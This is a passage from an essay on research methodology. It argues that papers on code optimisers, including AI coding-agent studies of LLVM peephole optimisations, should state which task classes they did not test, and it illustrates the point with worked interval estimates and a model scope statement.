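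Such a statement also makes the claim easier to test. If authors expect a speedup on "array loops in C", a failure on array loops from a physics program counts against their claim, but a failure on linked lists doesn't. Without the statement, the authors could dismiss the first failure as irrelevant, and a critic could treat the second as a refutation.

### What the error bar leaves out

Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, makes a statistical version of the argument. Researchers often choose a few test items from a much larger set, then calculate the uncertainty as if no other items existed. *Fixed effects* must stay the same for a repeat of the study to address the same question, while *random effects* can vary because the researchers regard the ones they used as a sample from a larger population.

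*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the difference with two possible titles for a brain-scanning paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but to support it they have to allow for the chance that other nouns and verbs would give a different result.

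The same applies to speedups. Suppose an optimiser speeds up five loops by 1.0×, 1.1×, 1.5×, 2.0× and 4.0×, for a geometric mean of about 1.68×. The researchers time each loop 25 times, and the measured speedup varies by about 5% from one run to the next. The standard error of the mean, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nr}}$$

Here n is the number of loops, r the number of runs per loop, σₑ the timing noise, and σᵤ the spread of speedups between loops. Researchers who treat the loops as a fixed list leave out the σᵤ term.

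| How the researchers treat the five loops | Sources of uncertainty included | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a fixed list | Timing noise | 1.66× to 1.69× |
| As a random sample of similar loops | Timing noise and differences between loops | 0.84× to 3.35× |

The narrow interval is correct for someone who will only run these five loops, but it gives no information about a sixth. The wide interval describes the average speedup for similar loops, and it includes the possibility of an average slowdown. Timing each loop 100 times as often would make the narrow interval ten times narrower but hardly change the wide one. Testing 50 loops with the same spread would reduce the wide interval to about 1.43× to 1.96×.

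Yarkoni shows how much this can matter by reanalysing a large study of eyewitness memory. More than 2,000 people at 31 sites took part, and those who described a criminal's face in words were later worse at recognising it. But everyone had watched the same video. When Yarkoni recalculated the result on the assumption that the effect varies between videos, the interval included zero, even though he assumed less variation than the study had estimated between sites. He had to assume an amount because a study with one video can't measure variation between videos, so his calculation doesn't show that the effect is absent with other videos.

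A benchmark can have thousands of tests and still cover few independent tasks. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to add *peephole optimisations* (rules that replace a few instructions with more efficient ones) to the LLVM compiler. They checked the agents' code with 18,673 test cases, but generated them all from the tests for 19 changes that human developers had made. For a claim about new optimisations, the sample size is closer to 19 than to 18,673. The researchers partly allow for this in their main comparison with human developers by averaging the results for each change, then weighting all 19 changes equally.

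### Useful and empty statements of limits

Xu and colleagues also state a useful limit on their results. In that comparison, the agents' compiler changes improved between 8.8% and 16.5% of the test cases, compared with 16.4% for the human developers' changes. In a note with the table, they explain that these percentages are for comparing agents, "rather than estimates of absolute optimization performance". This warns readers against concluding that the agents' changes would speed up 9% or 16% of ordinary code.

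Their section on threats to validity is also mostly specific. They say that they estimated speed only for x86 processors, that their correctness checker can't decide every case, that agents give different answers on different runs, and that answers might have leaked into the training data. For each problem, they describe what they did about it or why they expect the effect to be small.

One caveat in that section, "profitability on other architectures may differ", would be uninformative by itself because it is true of almost any study of compiler performance. It is useful here because the researchers name the processor they used and explain why they expect other processors to make little difference.

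The section doesn't discuss other kinds of compiler optimisation, such as vectorisation or inlining. The paper's subtitle mentions peephole optimisations, but someone who sees only the main title might be misled. The researchers chose peephole optimisations partly because the code changes are usually small and local, which is a reason to doubt that the results extend to optimisations that require changes throughout a compiler. Saying so would have been more useful than another warning about processors.

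Peng and colleagues state one limit of their tests usefully but also make a claim that is too broad. They explain that they studied the effect of repeated feedback only on SciMark2 because of "the high cost of repeated profiling and optimization on other benchmarks", so readers know which suite the finding covers and why. But they also write that SysLLMatic "readily generalizes across languages and benchmark suites", after testing C++ on small programs and Java on kernels and applications. They reason that the system works by prompting a language model, and a prompt could in principle contain code in any language. That makes it easy to run the system on Python or Rust code, but doesn't show that it would make the code faster.

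### Four objections

No report could list every kind of task it left out, so Simons and colleagues suggest a shorter list. Authors should mention the limits they know about, those that follow from the subject of the study, and any others that experts might consider important. They can skip the obvious ones and finish with a standard sentence that begins "We have no reason to believe that the results depend on other characteristics". For a code optimiser, a practical rule is to name the classes of program on which a likely reader would try it. For example, a paper about C loops should mention C programs that use linked lists but doesn't need to mention database queries.

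A second worry is that authors would soon copy the same generic paragraph into every paper. This is a real risk, especially if a conference checks only that the paragraph exists. Reviewers could detect copying by asking whether the text would be equally true in a different paper. "Results may vary on other programs" fits almost any paper, whereas "none of the 14 loops that call other functions became faster" reports a specific result. Requiring numbers, such as how many tasks the authors tried in each class, would make copying harder, but it would not help if busy reviewers skipped the statement.

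Authors may also fear that admitting limits will get their paper rejected, and they could be right. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may find a study less interesting if it includes a restrictive statement, and that journals currently reward broad claims. They propose that journals require a statement from everyone, so that honest authors don't compete with authors who keep quiet. Until then, an author who volunteers one gets some protection from later embarrassment and may inspire others to test the limits, but those benefits could easily be too small to outweigh a rejection. The risk of rejection is therefore a good argument for making scope statements compulsory, though SIGPLAN chose not to make its checklist compulsory.

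A report should name the tasks it did not test even though new benchmarks often fill the gaps left by earlier ones, because that correction can be slow and people make decisions in the meantime. SWE-bench tested work on large projects that HumanEval had left out, and researchers started to vary heap sizes. But psychology is not an encouraging precedent. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* reports that social psychologists were already complaining during an earlier crisis that their findings failed to generalise. Simons and colleagues argue that strong claims tend to survive even after later research reveals their limits.

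Scope statements could also speed up self-correction by showing other researchers which classes of tasks to test next. Without them, the limits of a finding may become known only after something goes wrong. The blog post *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* remarks that authors sometimes seem to remember the conditions on a finding only after a failed replication.

### A model scope statement

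Suppose an invented study uses a language model to rewrite loops from a compiler suite. Its scope statement could read:

> We tried our tool on the 60 of the suite's 150 loops that Clang failed to vectorise at its highest standard optimisation level. It made 24 faster, by a geometric mean of 2.0×, and left the other 36 unchanged, including all 14 that call other functions or can stop early. The geometric mean over all 60 is 1.32×. The baseline is the original loop, built with the same compiler and run on the same x86 server. We did not test whole applications, programs that use linked lists or trees, recursive code, or programs that wait for a disk or network. The tool removes dependences between iterations so that the compiler can vectorise a loop, and we therefore expect gains on array loops with similar dependences in other numerical code. We have no such reason to expect gains on lists,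 trees, recursion or waiting time. The gain for a whole application will depend on how much of its running time it spends in suitable loops.

Naming the untested tasks separates what the researchers measured from what they expect. It also distinguishes the 14 loops that showed no gain from the kinds of program that nobody tried, because a measured failure is much stronger evidence against a gain than a missing test.

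An overclaiming version would be "Our AI tool makes code twice as fast". The 2.0× was measured, but the sentence omits the failures, the selection and the baseline, and it replaces "loops" with "code".

The main limits also need to be in the abstract, since many people read nothing else. One sentence is enough: "The tool sped up 24 of 60 loops that Clang could not vectorise, for a mean of 1.32× over all 60, and we did not test whole programs." Yarkoni gives similar advice about titles. He would replace "Hot head, warm heart: Anger increases economic charity" with a duller title that describes what the experiment measured, namely that a temporary manipulation of self-reported anger influences small, hypothetical donations.

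### One cheap extra test

Testing more loops from the same suite would make the 1.32× figure more precise but wouldn't extend it to another task class. Testing variants of the same tasks also takes little effort and can reveal hidden faults. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed LLVM's existing tests for one optimisation in all three attempts. But each time, its version did worse than the human developers' version on at least one of the generated variants. Such variants test a claim more thoroughly within one class, but they don't extend it to other classes either.

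Researchers who want to make a broader claim should test the class of tasks most likely to disprove it. In the invented study, researchers who want to write about "C programs" could try the tool on five programs that use linked lists, where they expect no gain. They would need to check correctness and slowdowns as well as speed. If nothing changes, they can report linked lists as tested without gain instead of untested, and the result supports their explanation of how the tool works. If several programs become faster, as in Asanović's test of integer programs, the tool is more widely useful than they thought, and their explanation is incomplete.

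The test is more convincing if researchers write down a precise prediction first. Yarkoni quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl's point that correctly predicting rain at some time in April is only weak evidence for a weather theory. Predicting the right days is much stronger evidence, and predicting the right number of millimetres is stronger still. For the optimiser, a suitable prediction would be that no linked-list program's running time changes by more than 2%, while array loops with a particular kind of dependence speed up by at least 1.5×.

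Five programs are too few to estimate how often the tool helps or does harm. If the five are a random sample of their class and none slows down, the share of programs in that class that would slow down could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers could report that none of the five slowed down, but not that the tool is safe to use on linked lists.
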